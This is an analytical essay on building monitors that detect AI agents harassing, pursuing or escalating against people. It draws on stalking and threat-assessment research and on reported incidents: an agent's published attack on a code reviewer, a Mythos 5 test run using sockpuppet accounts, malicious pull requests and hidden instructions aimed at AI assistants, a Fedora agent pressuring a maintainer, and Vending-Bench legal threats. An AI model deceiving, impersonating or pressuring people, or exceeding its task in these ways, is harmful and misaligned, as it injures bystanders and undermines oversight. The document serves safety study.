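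By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. The operator told it to set its own reminders to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects and respond to comments, and to keep a blog so that the operator could read about its work without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (The published denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not".) After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied that it should act more professionally. The agent itself also commented that corrective guidance came only after the incident, though Shambaugh found that comment confused and gave it little weight.

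The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a plain text document that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session and may edit. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and call things out. The line that has attracted most attention is headed "Don't stand down" and includes the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file also contained restraints. Its "only real rule" was that the agent should not be an asshole or leak private material, and that everything else was fair game.

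This file may have made the attack more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation. In hindsight, if an agent has instructions not to let humans bully it, and a human rejects its code because it is an AI, a text about discrimination and fighting back is a fairly predictable continuation. But Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak, the kind of elaborate trick prompt people use to get round a model's safety training. Files much like it are presumably common among OpenClaw users, and as far as is known, most of their agents have not published attacks on anyone.

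It is also unclear who wrote the crucial lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech were added to the file, but guessed that the agent had picked them up after being connected to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. Some lines have misspellings that suggest a person wrote them, while others read as if a model did.

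### How likely is it that the agent acted alone?

Before the operator appeared, 404 Media noted in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that no one could tell from the public record whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh has since estimated the odds of the different possibilities.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it |
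|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Regular activity for 59 hours; research and long posts produced too fast for a person; an apology and no further attacks, which doesn't fit a troll |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and released no private logs; the agent could receive messages throughout |
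| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted it by hand in a chat | 5% | No attack of this type had happened before; one study estimated that people were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook |

These estimates come from the target himself, though he sets out the evidence on each side with some care. The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, but much weaker evidence against an operator ordering the attack, because an agent can work for three days and still have received a one-line message in the eighth hour. The strongest evidence against an order is probably the apology, together with the fact that no one had much reason to expect the article to attract attention. Neither is conclusive, so 20% for a directed attack doesn't seem too high.

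Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes an operator who wrote a combative file from an agent that made its own file more combative through repeated edits. He thinks the truth is probably a mixture of the two. The answer affects how much blame a careless operator deserves, but it makes little difference to the monitor, because the draft and the upload would have looked much the same in each case.

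### Counting words

A monitor that reads thousands of trajectories needs an automatic way to find grievance. Threat assessors already have one for human writing. In *The Grievance Dictionary*, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) asked 21 specialists, with an average of 16 years' experience, what they look for in a threatening text. They condensed the answers into 22 categories, including grievance, fixation, desperation, planning, weaponry and jealousy. Thirteen doctoral students suggested words for each category, software added related words, and 2,318 people rated how well each word fitted. The version the team tested keeps only words with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. A text's score in a category is the share of its words on that category's list. Another version weights each word by its rating.

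The grievance list includes "wrong", "disappointed" and "injustice", and the fixation list includes "obsess", "possess" and "watch". These are the two least reliable of the 22 lists, as measured by internal consistency, which is high when texts that use one word on a list also tend to use the others. The maximum score is 1, and questionnaire designers usually want at least 0.7. Word lists always score lower, because people rarely repeat an idea in several synonyms. The average here was 0.30, while grievance scored 0.15 and fixation 0.18. The Dutch, German and Italian versions did no better overall. *Translating the Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) advises caution in using the Italian fixation list at all, because its words tended slightly not to occur together.

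Comparisons between groups of writers are more mixed. Excerpts from the manifestos of lone attackers scored higher than ordinary blog and forum posts in 21 categories, including grievance, but slightly lower in one, fixation. In another comparison, one group of people wrote both abusive texts aimed at politicians and neutral essays recording their passing thoughts. The neutral essays scored clearly higher on both grievance and fixation, probably because words such as "disappointed" and "watch" come up when people write about themselves. In the team's own tests, the fixation score correlated more strongly with first-person words and words about insight than with anything hostile.

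The team also trained a classifier on the 22 scores to separate manifestos from ordinary posts. It found 94% of the manifesto excerpts, but only 17% of the texts it labelled as an attacker's were correctly labelled. A classifier they trained on manifestos and blog posts did little better than chance on posts from an extremist forum and flagged almost all of them.

An agent's log would be harder still for a word counter. The dictionary's murder list includes "kill" and "fatal", but programmers kill a process when they stop it, and many tools begin error messages with "fatal". The surveillance list includes "monitor", which is also a common computing term. A word counter might well have given a high score to *Two Hours of War*, which mentions a battle and a target, but it would probably also have given high scores to logs of routine server maintenance.

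### Reading the whole post

Tian and Rizoiu tested how much context helps. They kept the 22 categories but used language models instead of word lists to judge whether the writer of a sentence is expressing each one. Context matters because a sentence that condemns a threat can contain the same words as a threat, while "Tomorrow, they will answer for it" is menacing without any obviously violent words.

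They first re-examined an existing set of 2,000 sentences in five languages on which the dictionary had seemed to perform reasonably well. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a sentence that really contains a category gets a higher score than one that doesn't. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1. The dictionary averaged 0.686 on half of the set, but the sentences in that half had all been chosen because the dictionary gave them high scores. On the other half, labelled "random", it averaged 0.500.

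The way the set was built guaranteed the result of about 0.5 on the second half, which is easy to misread as a collapse. That half, which wasn't random either, consisted of sentences the dictionary had scored near zero, 985 of the 1,000 at exactly zero, and a scorer can't rank sentences it has tied. For a fair test, Tian and Rizoiu drew 1,500 new sentences without consulting the dictionary first. It reached 0.628 on these, so it is weak on ordinary text but not worthless. Its misses are more worrying. In the second half, where it detected almost nothing, three human raters agreed that 228 of the 1,000 sentences showed at least one category, though usually only slightly or ambiguously.

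The new random sample also gives a first estimate of how common such language is. Raters marked 12.9% of the sentences as showing at least one of the 22 categories, and a slight or ambiguous trace was enough. Because the categories also include frustration, loneliness, religion and family conflict, this isn't the share of sentences that express a grievance, and it certainly isn't the share of people who are dangerous. The sentences came from public Facebook posts about subjects such as protests, bushfires, the World Cup and Taylor Swift's tours. Even so, the figure is high enough to rule out a monitor that flags every message with one marked sentence. If each sentence had an independent 12.9% chance of being marked, a message of 20 sentences would contain at least one marked sentence 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower because marked sentences tend to cluster in the same posts,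 but the monitor would still flag far too many messages.

To measure the value of context, the researchers trained the same model twice, once on each sentence alone and once on each sentence with the post it came from. They compared the two versions by average precision, which is high when ranking the sentences by score puts the real cases near the top and low when harmless sentences are mixed in among them. Adding the full post raised average precision from 0.14 to 0.20 on sentences the dictionary had missed and from 0.29 to 0.36 on the random sample. Context helped most with quotations, implied grievances and meanings that ran across sentences.

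These are real improvements on a low starting point, but a reviewer working down such a list would still read many harmless sentences. Qwen3, an open general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.25 on the random sample when given only the definitions as a prompt, barely above the dictionary's 0.21. Today's strongest models would probably do better. Tian and Rizoiu also say that a high score is not evidence of intent or of future violence.

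Two of their rules should carry over to agents. The first is to count only what the author expressed and ignore quoted material unless the author endorsed it. An agent that handles customer complaints reads many furious messages, and the monitor has to separate those from the agent's own words. The second is to read in context, which for an agent means much more than the surrounding post. A monitor would have needed the closing comment from earlier in the log to tell that the motive in Rathbun's article had no support. Giving a capable model the whole trajectory and asking it a question about the four elements looks more promising than 22 separate scores, but this would have to be tested on real agent logs.

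### Does the stated grievance cause anything?

If a monitor does find a grievance narrative, one view is that the narrative does not explain the attack. The personality file included an instruction to have strong opinions, the training data contain countless quarrels about gatekeeping in open source, and the model produced text typical of such a quarrel. On this view, the instructions and training produced both the attack and the reasons given for it, and the reasons did not help cause the attack.

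That could be right about the first article, but it is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because agents read their own notes. According to Rathbun's file, the agent's saved files were its memory, and it should read and update them. If a later session loads a list of next steps that includes appealing over Shambaugh's head, that list becomes part of the input and can change what the agent does, whether or not any resentment was ever behind it.

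The question can be tested on a particular agent in a way that it can't be on a person. An operator can restore the agent to the moment after the refusal and run it a hundred times as it was, a hundred times without the line "Don't stand down", and a hundred times with the accusing notes rewritten in neutral language. If attacks become rarer when only the notes change, the notes were a cause. It is probably too late to do this for Rathbun, because the operator switched between models and has released no private logs, so nobody else can restore that moment.

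A monitor can hold an upload without knowing whether it expresses a grievance or imitates one, since the article would have done Shambaugh the same damage either way. The answer matters more for what the operator does next. If the hostility comes from a note about one person, deleting the note may be enough. If it comes from the personality file, the next reviewer who turns down the agent's code is at about as much risk as the last one, and watching only for further mentions of the last reviewer's name would be a mistake.

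The absence of a recorded grievance proves little either way. An agent instructed to always be polite could look up a reviewer's employer, write to his manager and publish a courteous article full of false claims about him without logging any complaint.

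## Repeated contact: when an agent does not take no for an answer

A monitor can detect repeated contact by counting messages, even if the agent is courteous. But most repetition is harmless. People chase invoices, send reminders and call back when nobody answers, and agents do the same on their behalf. Researchers and legislators differ considerably on how much unwanted contact from a person is too much.

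### How much contact counts as stalking

*Cutting edge* (Mullen, Pathé and Purcell, 2000) defines stalking as persistent attempts to impose unwanted communication or contact on someone. Researchers need a threshold for "persistent". In 1999 Mullen's group required at least ten intrusions over at least four weeks, which was deliberately cautious. In 2004 Purcell, Pathé and Mullen proposed two weeks as the point at which harassment becomes stalking. Later studies have usually combined the two-week threshold with a minimum of five intrusions and fear in the victim.

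Criminal law requires fewer acts and sets no minimum period. The US federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, covers people who use the mail or the internet for a "course of conduct" against someone, intending to kill, injure, harass or intimidate them. The conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be of a kind that causes substantial emotional distress. Section 2266 defines a course of conduct as a pattern of two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions when there is only one target. It applies if the pursuer knows or ought to know that the conduct amounts to harassment, which includes causing alarm or distress.

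| Test | Minimum count | Minimum period | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullen's group, 1999 | 10 intrusions | Four weeks | The contact is unwanted |
| Purcell, Pathé and Mullen, 2004 | Repeated intrusions | Two weeks | The contact is unwanted |
| Later research | 5 intrusions | More than two weeks | The victim is afraid |
| US federal law | 2 acts | None | Intent, and fear or distress |
| England and Wales | 2 occasions | None | The pursuer knows or ought to know |

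The two occasions can be very close together. In *Kelly v DPP* (2002), the High Court in London held that three abusive phone calls within about five minutes could be a course of conduct, even though the woman listened to all three voicemails in one go. Both statutes were written for human pursuers, and who is responsible when an agent sends the messages is a separate question. But the number of occasions the statutes require can be applied to agents without change, unlike the research thresholds.

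### What two weeks means for a fast agent

A time threshold makes sense for people. Someone who sends a string of furious texts on a Friday night has often stopped by Monday, but a person still sending them two weeks later has slept, gone to work and perhaps talked to a friend in the meantime. The two weeks probably matter less in themselves than as a rough measure of how many chances the person has had to stop.

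An agent can have several chances to heed a refusal in a single afternoon. Suppose a letting agency's agent messages a tenant every ten seconds from 3.00 to 3.50 in the morning. It sends 300 messages, but the tenant is asleep and can't object. Another agency's agent writes to its tenant once, he asks it to stop, and it writes three more times that afternoon, ignoring a fresh objection each time. Neither episode lasts close to two weeks. The first could easily be a fault in a loop. The second is more worrying, though it involves only four messages, because the agent carried on after each of three refusals.

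It may be better to count occasions, each of which is a group of contacts. A new occasion would begin when the target replies, a new run starts, or the agent switches to another account or channel, and in any case after a day. By this count, the night-time agent has one occasion and the afternoon agent has four. The operator still needs an hourly cap on messages, because it detects different faults.

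### The AISI incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of an agent persisting with a real person comes from a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated company network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In ten runs, agents took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

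The 17 actions came from nine of the 43 Mythos runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other two came from one of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that AISI didn't offer the figures as a comparison and may not have tested the two models under the same conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single 34.5-hour run.

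In that run, the Mythos agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found two software developers by coincidence. One developer's project name matched a keyword from the exercise, and the other's email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither had anything to do with AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that it could reach the hidden data by getting malicious code into one of their projects. It researched both developers, confirmed that one email address was live and used past activity to estimate when its target would be online. Then it opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that combined a working bug fix with malicious code.

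Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, came across the pull request while looking for projects to help with, and posted a warning. The agent denied everything and replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also posted from a second account, in the name of an engineer supposedly living in Germany, claiming to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. The agent had planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to extracts from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

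This nearly worked on Demir. In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers, he says the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to check his suspicions and then stood by them. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said of the agent.

Meanwhile, the agent emailed both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers through an online service. The Decoder reports that it wrote to a Danish-speaking maintainer in Danish. When people challenged the malicious code, the agent substituted another version, using three in all. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving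 the test system and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

In a separate run, another Mythos agent published its GitHub login details for other agents in the exercise to use. It later added instructions for working together, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Later agents found and used accounts left behind in this way.

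### Test conditions, and what the agent believed

AISI made the conditions unusually permissive by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against hacking and not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, but agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

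The security writer Bruce Schneier read the published prompt and argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. A reader commenting on his post quotes a line of the prompt that told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed and to try different methods and tools. This is sensible advice for getting into a locked server, but it comes close to an instruction to harass when the obstacle is a volunteer who has been warned off the agent's code. People who write prompts for agents generally want persistence against technical obstacles, and unless they say otherwise, nothing in the prompt tells the agent to treat a person's refusal differently.

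It is unclear whether the agent believed it was dealing with real people. iTnews quotes reasoning in which it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it also seems to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise. In October, AISI's researchers published a follow-up based on simulated replays, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that the agent had poor grounds for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore favoured continuing, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

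Their main experiment restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet when they gave it the same information and asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 edits, the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

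The other 22 samples are at least as useful as the three failures, which attracted most attention. An explicit prohibition changed the model's conduct far more than any amount of evidence pointing to the same conclusion. A person's refusal may work similarly. If the history society's log records the photographer's "no" only as "permission still pending", a later run has to infer that it should leave her alone. It would be safer for the agent's software to record "do not contact her again about the photograph". The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it was a simulation and the prohibition appeared in the agent's own summary rather than coming from the target.

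A monitor should ignore the agent's claims about whether the target is real. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can make misconduct harder to catch, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse. The monitor should count any email to a working address outside the test network as contact with a real person.

### Counting by target

Demir thought three people were taking part in the argument, but it was only him and the agent. Anyone counting contacts by sender would have made the same mistake. The agent contacted the two developers by several routes, and each company involved could see only part of this contact.

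| Route | What the agent sent | Who could have counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request, first account | The code, a denial, thanks to the second account | GitHub |
| Same page, second account | An endorsement of the code | GitHub, as a different user |
| Bug report | Hidden instructions aimed at AI coding assistants | GitHub |
| Email | Messages to the developers under invented names | The email providers |
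| File-transfer service | Five transfers | The service |

No row contains enough contacts to look alarming. The campaign becomes visible only when someone groups the contacts by recipient, and only AISI had a log that made this possible, but nobody was reading it during the run. The Record reports that the 122 runs produced more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, and AISI reviewed them only after its network alert.

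The second run causes a further problem, because an account that one agent leaves for others to use no longer corresponds to a single agent. A count for each run would also restart at zero whenever a new agent took over the pursuit. The monitor therefore has to keep its count under the target's name and carry it across accounts, channels and runs. The count should include contacts with the target's family, colleagues and software assistants if they concern the target. The hidden instructions in the bug report were an attempt to influence the project through its maintainer's tools, much as a stalker might manipulate someone's secretary.

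This creates a privacy risk. To recognise that a GitHub username, a work email and a phone number belong to one woman, the monitor needs a small file on her, which is what a stalker would want. Linking only the addresses that the agent itself has found or used, and deleting the file when the case closes, could limit the damage. The monitor would then miss contact through an address that the agent never connected with her, but an agent that doesn't know it is writing to the same woman isn't pursuing her in the relevant sense.

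### Conduct after a refusal

Total volume is a poor guide to fixation, even when the monitor counts it correctly. The software that sent more than 500 messages after Chris Boyd gave it access to iMessage wasn't pursuing anyone. In another of AISI's runs, Mythos created 145 code repositories and 33 releases, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, and there is no sign that it aimed them at a particular person. Five file transfers, some emails and a few comments on a web page would be a low volume for a sales agent, even for a single morning.

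The agent's response to Demir's warning is much more informative. An ordinary contributor accused of hiding malicious code might be indignant, explain the suspicious lines or withdraw them. This agent denied the accusation, used a second account to pose as a stranger endorsing its work, altered the record and kept trying to get the change accepted. Those acts make sense only if it had registered the objection and was trying to get around it. A monitor could have flagged the agent as soon as the second account posted, because an agent has hardly any innocent reason to impersonate an independent supporter.

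Strictly, though, Demir hadn't refused anything, because he was a bystander who didn't speak for the maintainer. But if the monitor had waited for the maintainer's answer, most of the deception would already have taken place. It seems sensible to treat a public challenge to a request as a provisional refusal. The agent may answer it once, openly and from the same account, and should then wait for the person entitled to decide.

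After a refusal, the monitor can look for attempts to get around it as well as further messages. Repeating the request is the least serious response. Taking it to someone else, as the history society's agent did when it wrote to the photographer's manager, is more serious. Using a new identity is more serious still, because it is meant to get past a refusal that the target believes is still in force. Some of the evidence will exist only in the agent's reasoning. The Mythos agent considered using a new identity, which a monitor that counted only outgoing messages would have missed.

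An agent that stops contacting someone hasn't necessarily accepted the refusal. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical barriers in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Several of the other models mostly cited the harm, or the fact that the target was outside the exercise. Both kinds of agent would look identical from their outgoing messages at the time, but one held back by practical barriers may start again as soon as it finds a way past them.

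### The Fedora agent

On 7 April 2026 an agent began using the account of a contributor to Fedora, a free operating system maintained by volunteers and employed developers. Over about seven weeks it filed and reassigned bug reports, while two GitHub accounts submitted changes to five projects, according to AI Beat (2026). On 27 May Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, wrote to the account's owner and copied in two public mailing lists. He had found dozens of reports that the account had assigned to itself but had no power to resolve, and others it had closed with dubious explanations.

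In the most serious example, the agent proposed an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The maintainer objected. According to Williamson, the agent responded with one machine-written justification after another until the maintainer was overwhelmed and accepted the change. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the account's owner told Williamson that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had nothing to do with it. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, according to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. It remains unclear who was running the agent.

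The Fedora agent would easily pass a two-week threshold, but for the wrong reason. It was active for seven weeks across a whole project, and most of the many people affected probably had to deal with it only once or twice. The pressure that mattered was on one maintainer in one discussion. Counting contacts separately for each person would distinguish that pressure from the wider activity.

The refusal rule works less well in code review, where an objection normally invites a reply and good contributors often defend a correct change through several rounds. The Anaconda maintainer never gave a final no, and the discussion ended in a yes, so a monitor that counts contacts after a refusal would have recorded none. Williamson may have misread the exchange, and the maintainer may have found one of the arguments convincing. But if Williamson is right, the agent got its yes by exhausting the maintainer,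 which is a form of pressure the rule doesn't detect.

The Context (2026) explains why code review is vulnerable to repeated contact. A reviewer who sends work back relies on the contributor minding the rejection, and a human contributor also gets tired. An agent can produce another page of argument in seconds, while the reviewer may need an hour to establish that it is wrong. A better sign might be the number of objections that the agent answers without changing the code, running a test or adding a fact. After three such answers, for example, the agent could pause until its operator has read the discussion. An honest contributor with a correct patch would sometimes trigger the pause too, but the delay would do them little harm.

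### Reminders, appeals and legal papers

A rule against contact after a refusal can't be absolute, because some follow-up is legitimate even when the recipient dislikes it. The cases in the table are invented.

| Follow-up | Why it is acceptable | What would make it a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| An archive hasn't answered a request for a week, and the agent sends a reminder | Silence isn't a refusal | A fifth reminder, or a message to the archivist's home address |
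| A planning officer rejects an application, and the agent lodges an appeal | The rules provide for a second decision by somebody else | Further messages to the officer while the appeal is pending |
| A landlord tells a tenant never to contact him again, and her agent arranges delivery of court papers | The law allows it, and he can't veto a lawsuit | Messages to his daughter asking her to make him settle |

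The history society's agent took the photographer's refusal to her manager, which resembled an appeal to someone more senior. But assuming she owned the rights to her photograph, her manager had no power to overrule her. He could only make her working life uncomfortable until she changed her mind, so the email was a way of putting pressure on her. The monitor has to check whether the new recipient is entitled to decide the question.

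As the example of the court papers shows, a clear refusal doesn't always settle the matter. The English Act exempts conduct that the law authorises and conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption should be just as narrow for an agent, covering delivery of the papers by a permitted route but no other messages to the landlord. The operator should also state in advance which refusals the agent may override, because an agent that could produce 15 kinds of bad argument for treating a maintainer as fictional could presumably also produce bad arguments for treating any email as legal service.

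Silence is harder to handle. Someone who ignores one message may be on holiday, but by the fourth they are probably refusing. Where to draw the line is a matter of convention, and two unanswered reminders seems a reasonable limit for most errands. After that, the agent can tell its operator that the archive hasn't replied, and somebody can call.

### Pressure as a means

The agent in the main AISI run showed no sign of interest in the maintainer himself. It was trying to get its code accepted, and it would probably have stopped pursuing him if it had found the hidden data some other way. Human stalkers are usually different. Stalking Risk Profile's *Types of Stalking* presents five types from a typology by Mullen, Pathé and Purcell: the rejected, the resentful, the intimacy seeker, the incompetent suitor and the predatory stalker. Stalkers of most of these types want something that only the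 victim can supply, such as a relationship, a reconciliation or revenge. The Mythos agent fits none of the five well. It is closer to a fraudster, who may study a victim as carefully as a stalker does but lose interest once the money arrives.

One could argue that the target deserves less protection from this kind of pressure, because it should end when the task does and involves no hatred or longing that might turn into something worse. American law also gives some weight to purpose. The federal statute requires an intent to harass, intimidate or do worse, and an agent that is only trying to get a change accepted may not seem to have that intent. In England, the test is mainly whether a reasonable person with the same information would realise that the conduct was harassment.

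But the target can't see the purpose. Two apparent strangers told Demir in detail that he was wrong, and he would have had the same doubts if the agent had borne him a grudge. The limit isn't reliable either, because an agent with an impossible task can go on for as long as its operator leaves it running. Purpose can justify contact, as it does when a tenant's agent delivers court papers, but that depends on whether the operator is entitled to make the demand, not on whether the agent has any interest in the person. So the same refusal should stop both kinds of agent.

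The difference matters more when the operator decides what to do next. Closing the task should stop an agent that was using someone as a means to complete it. If the contacts continue, that explanation was wrong. The operator can also check whether the agent has turned to somebody else. The Mythos agent had already contacted a second developer, and protecting only the first would not have stopped the emails to the second.

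## Escalation, leaked intentions and last-resort statements

Counting contacts can show that an agent is pursuing someone, but not how close it is to harming them. Assessors use the remaining seven warning behaviours to judge that. Here, an attack by an agent means an act that coerces or harms a person, such as sending a threat, publishing a false accusation, exposing a secret or reporting the person to the police without cause.

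### Seven signs in an agent's log

| Sign | In people | Nearest event in a trajectory | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Preparing an attack | Searching for the target's secrets, drafting a threat, opening an account to send it from | Close |
| Energy burst | A burst of activity about the target | More actions aimed at the target, or new tools and channels | Close, but faster |
| Direct threat | Warning the target or the police | A message telling the target that the agent will harm them | Close, but often the attack itself |
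| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent | A message to another person or agent; written reasoning and notes | Close for messages, loose for reasoning |
| Last resort | Seeing no way left but violence | A statement that every other option has failed | Loose |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior | A self-description as a fighter for some cause | Loose |
| Novel aggression | A first, unrelated act of violence | None | Absent |

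Pathway behaviour transfers well because an agent's preparations are mostly tool calls with timestamps, but most of those calls are also ordinary work. A monitor can check whether each search has a use other than putting pressure on the person. The history society's agent looked up the photographer's employer, which could have helped it reach her. Her divorce papers would have been useful only for pressuring her. The monitor has very little time, though, because an agent can go from research to attack within one response. By contrast, *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) found that in 11 attacks on German schools between 1999 and 2013, other people first noticed pathway behaviour a median of 360 days beforehand.

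In people, energy bursts usually come in the days or weeks before an attack, according to Deisinger. An agent's overall pace is a poor guide because many agents work at the same rate day and night, as did the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The monitor should count only actions aimed at the target, and should probably give more weight to their variety than to their frequency. For example, trying a second email address, posting publicly and messaging the target's colleague within an hour is more worrying than sending three reminders.

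A self-description is weak evidence because an operator may have written it. The phrase "scientific programming God" in Rathbun's personality file reflects the agent's setup and was there before anyone rejected its code. If, after a rejection, the agent itself edited the file to describe itself as a defender of AI contributors, that would fit the warning sign better, because the monitor could date the change.

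Novel aggression has no convincing equivalent in AI agents. A person who has never hurt anyone may not know whether they can until they commit a first assault. There is no reason to think an agent needs such a rehearsal before it sends a cruel email. It may test whether a filter blocks a message, but that is preparation and belongs under pathway.

Direct threats are easy to recognise, but a monitor that waits for one will usually be too late to stop an agent from coercing someone. The attackers whom Fein and Vossekuil studied gave their targets no direct warning, which would have made the attack harder. A blackmailer, however, has to tell the victim, so when an agent coerces someone, the threat is usually the harm itself.

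### A supplier dispute in Vending-Bench

The clearest published record of an agent escalating against one person comes from a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents a vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and orders stock from suppliers by email. A second AI model, the sub-agent, fills the machine and collects the cash. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, so the agents weren't writing to real people.

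In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, ordered goods from a supplier named Adrian Everett. It checked its storage once, before the delivery arrived, and wrongly concluded that he had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed him every day.

| Point in the run | What Haiku did | Demand | Signs present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the dispute | Checked the inventory once and decided that Everett had cheated it | None yet | A mistaken grievance |
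| The days after | Emailed him daily with notices of legal action | A deadline of 30 days, then shorter and shorter ones | Fixation, direct threat |
| Message 1081 | Sent a "FINAL 1-SECOND NOTICE" threatening "TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION" | $30,926.50 within one second | Direct threat, last-resort wording |
| Message 1319 | Told the sub-agent to prepare a small claims case, a press release and a social media campaign | $30,926.50 | Pathway, leakage, energy burst |
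| Message 1781 | Repeated the plan as a "QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION" | $54,520.50 | The same, in wilder language |

Backlund and Petersson number the one-second notice 1081 in one place and 1460 in another, so it may have come after the first plan, but the rest of the order is clear. The first demand was for $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. If Haiku calculated the last demand in the same way, it included $248 in fees and $54,000 for the destruction of the business. The total claim rose from 113 to 200 times the price of the goods.

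Haiku's direct threat appeared near the beginning, unlike in the school attacks. Ahlig and colleagues found that in all 11 of those cases, somebody had noticed another warning behaviour before the first threat or leak. But Haiku's early threats may not be comparable, because a 30-day notice of legal action is a normal business letter. The threats later became disproportionate to the dispute. A monitor could measure that by comparing the demand with the recorded loss, or by checking whether the agent repeats a demand before its own deadline has passed. Haiku gave Everett 30 days and wrote again the next day, so the second check would have raised a flag in the first week, long before the press release.

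Whoever read the flag could then have asked whether the goods had arrived. Checking the inventory again would have ended the dispute, which analyzing Haiku's tone would not have done. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain the original mistake, because sales stopped after 8 days on average across Haiku's five runs, while its working memory filled up only after 32.

The dispute was also less dangerous than it sounds, because the sub-agent could only stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and read the inventory. It could not file a claim or issue a press release, so in Fein and Vossekuil's terms, Haiku made threats but did not pose one. An agent with the same false belief and a publishing account would have posed a threat. Backlund and Petersson chose this run because it was the clearest and most worrying of its kind, so it shows what escalation can look like but can't be used to estimate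 how often it happens.

In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated without targeting a person. It also misunderstood a delivery, tried to contact a management team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing cyber financial crime". Its language escalated as steeply as Haiku's, but it accused nobody by name. An operator would want to know about that run, though not because an individual was at risk.

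### How later models behave

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents each run one machine. Some models now err in the other direction. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and once paid before it had an order specification.

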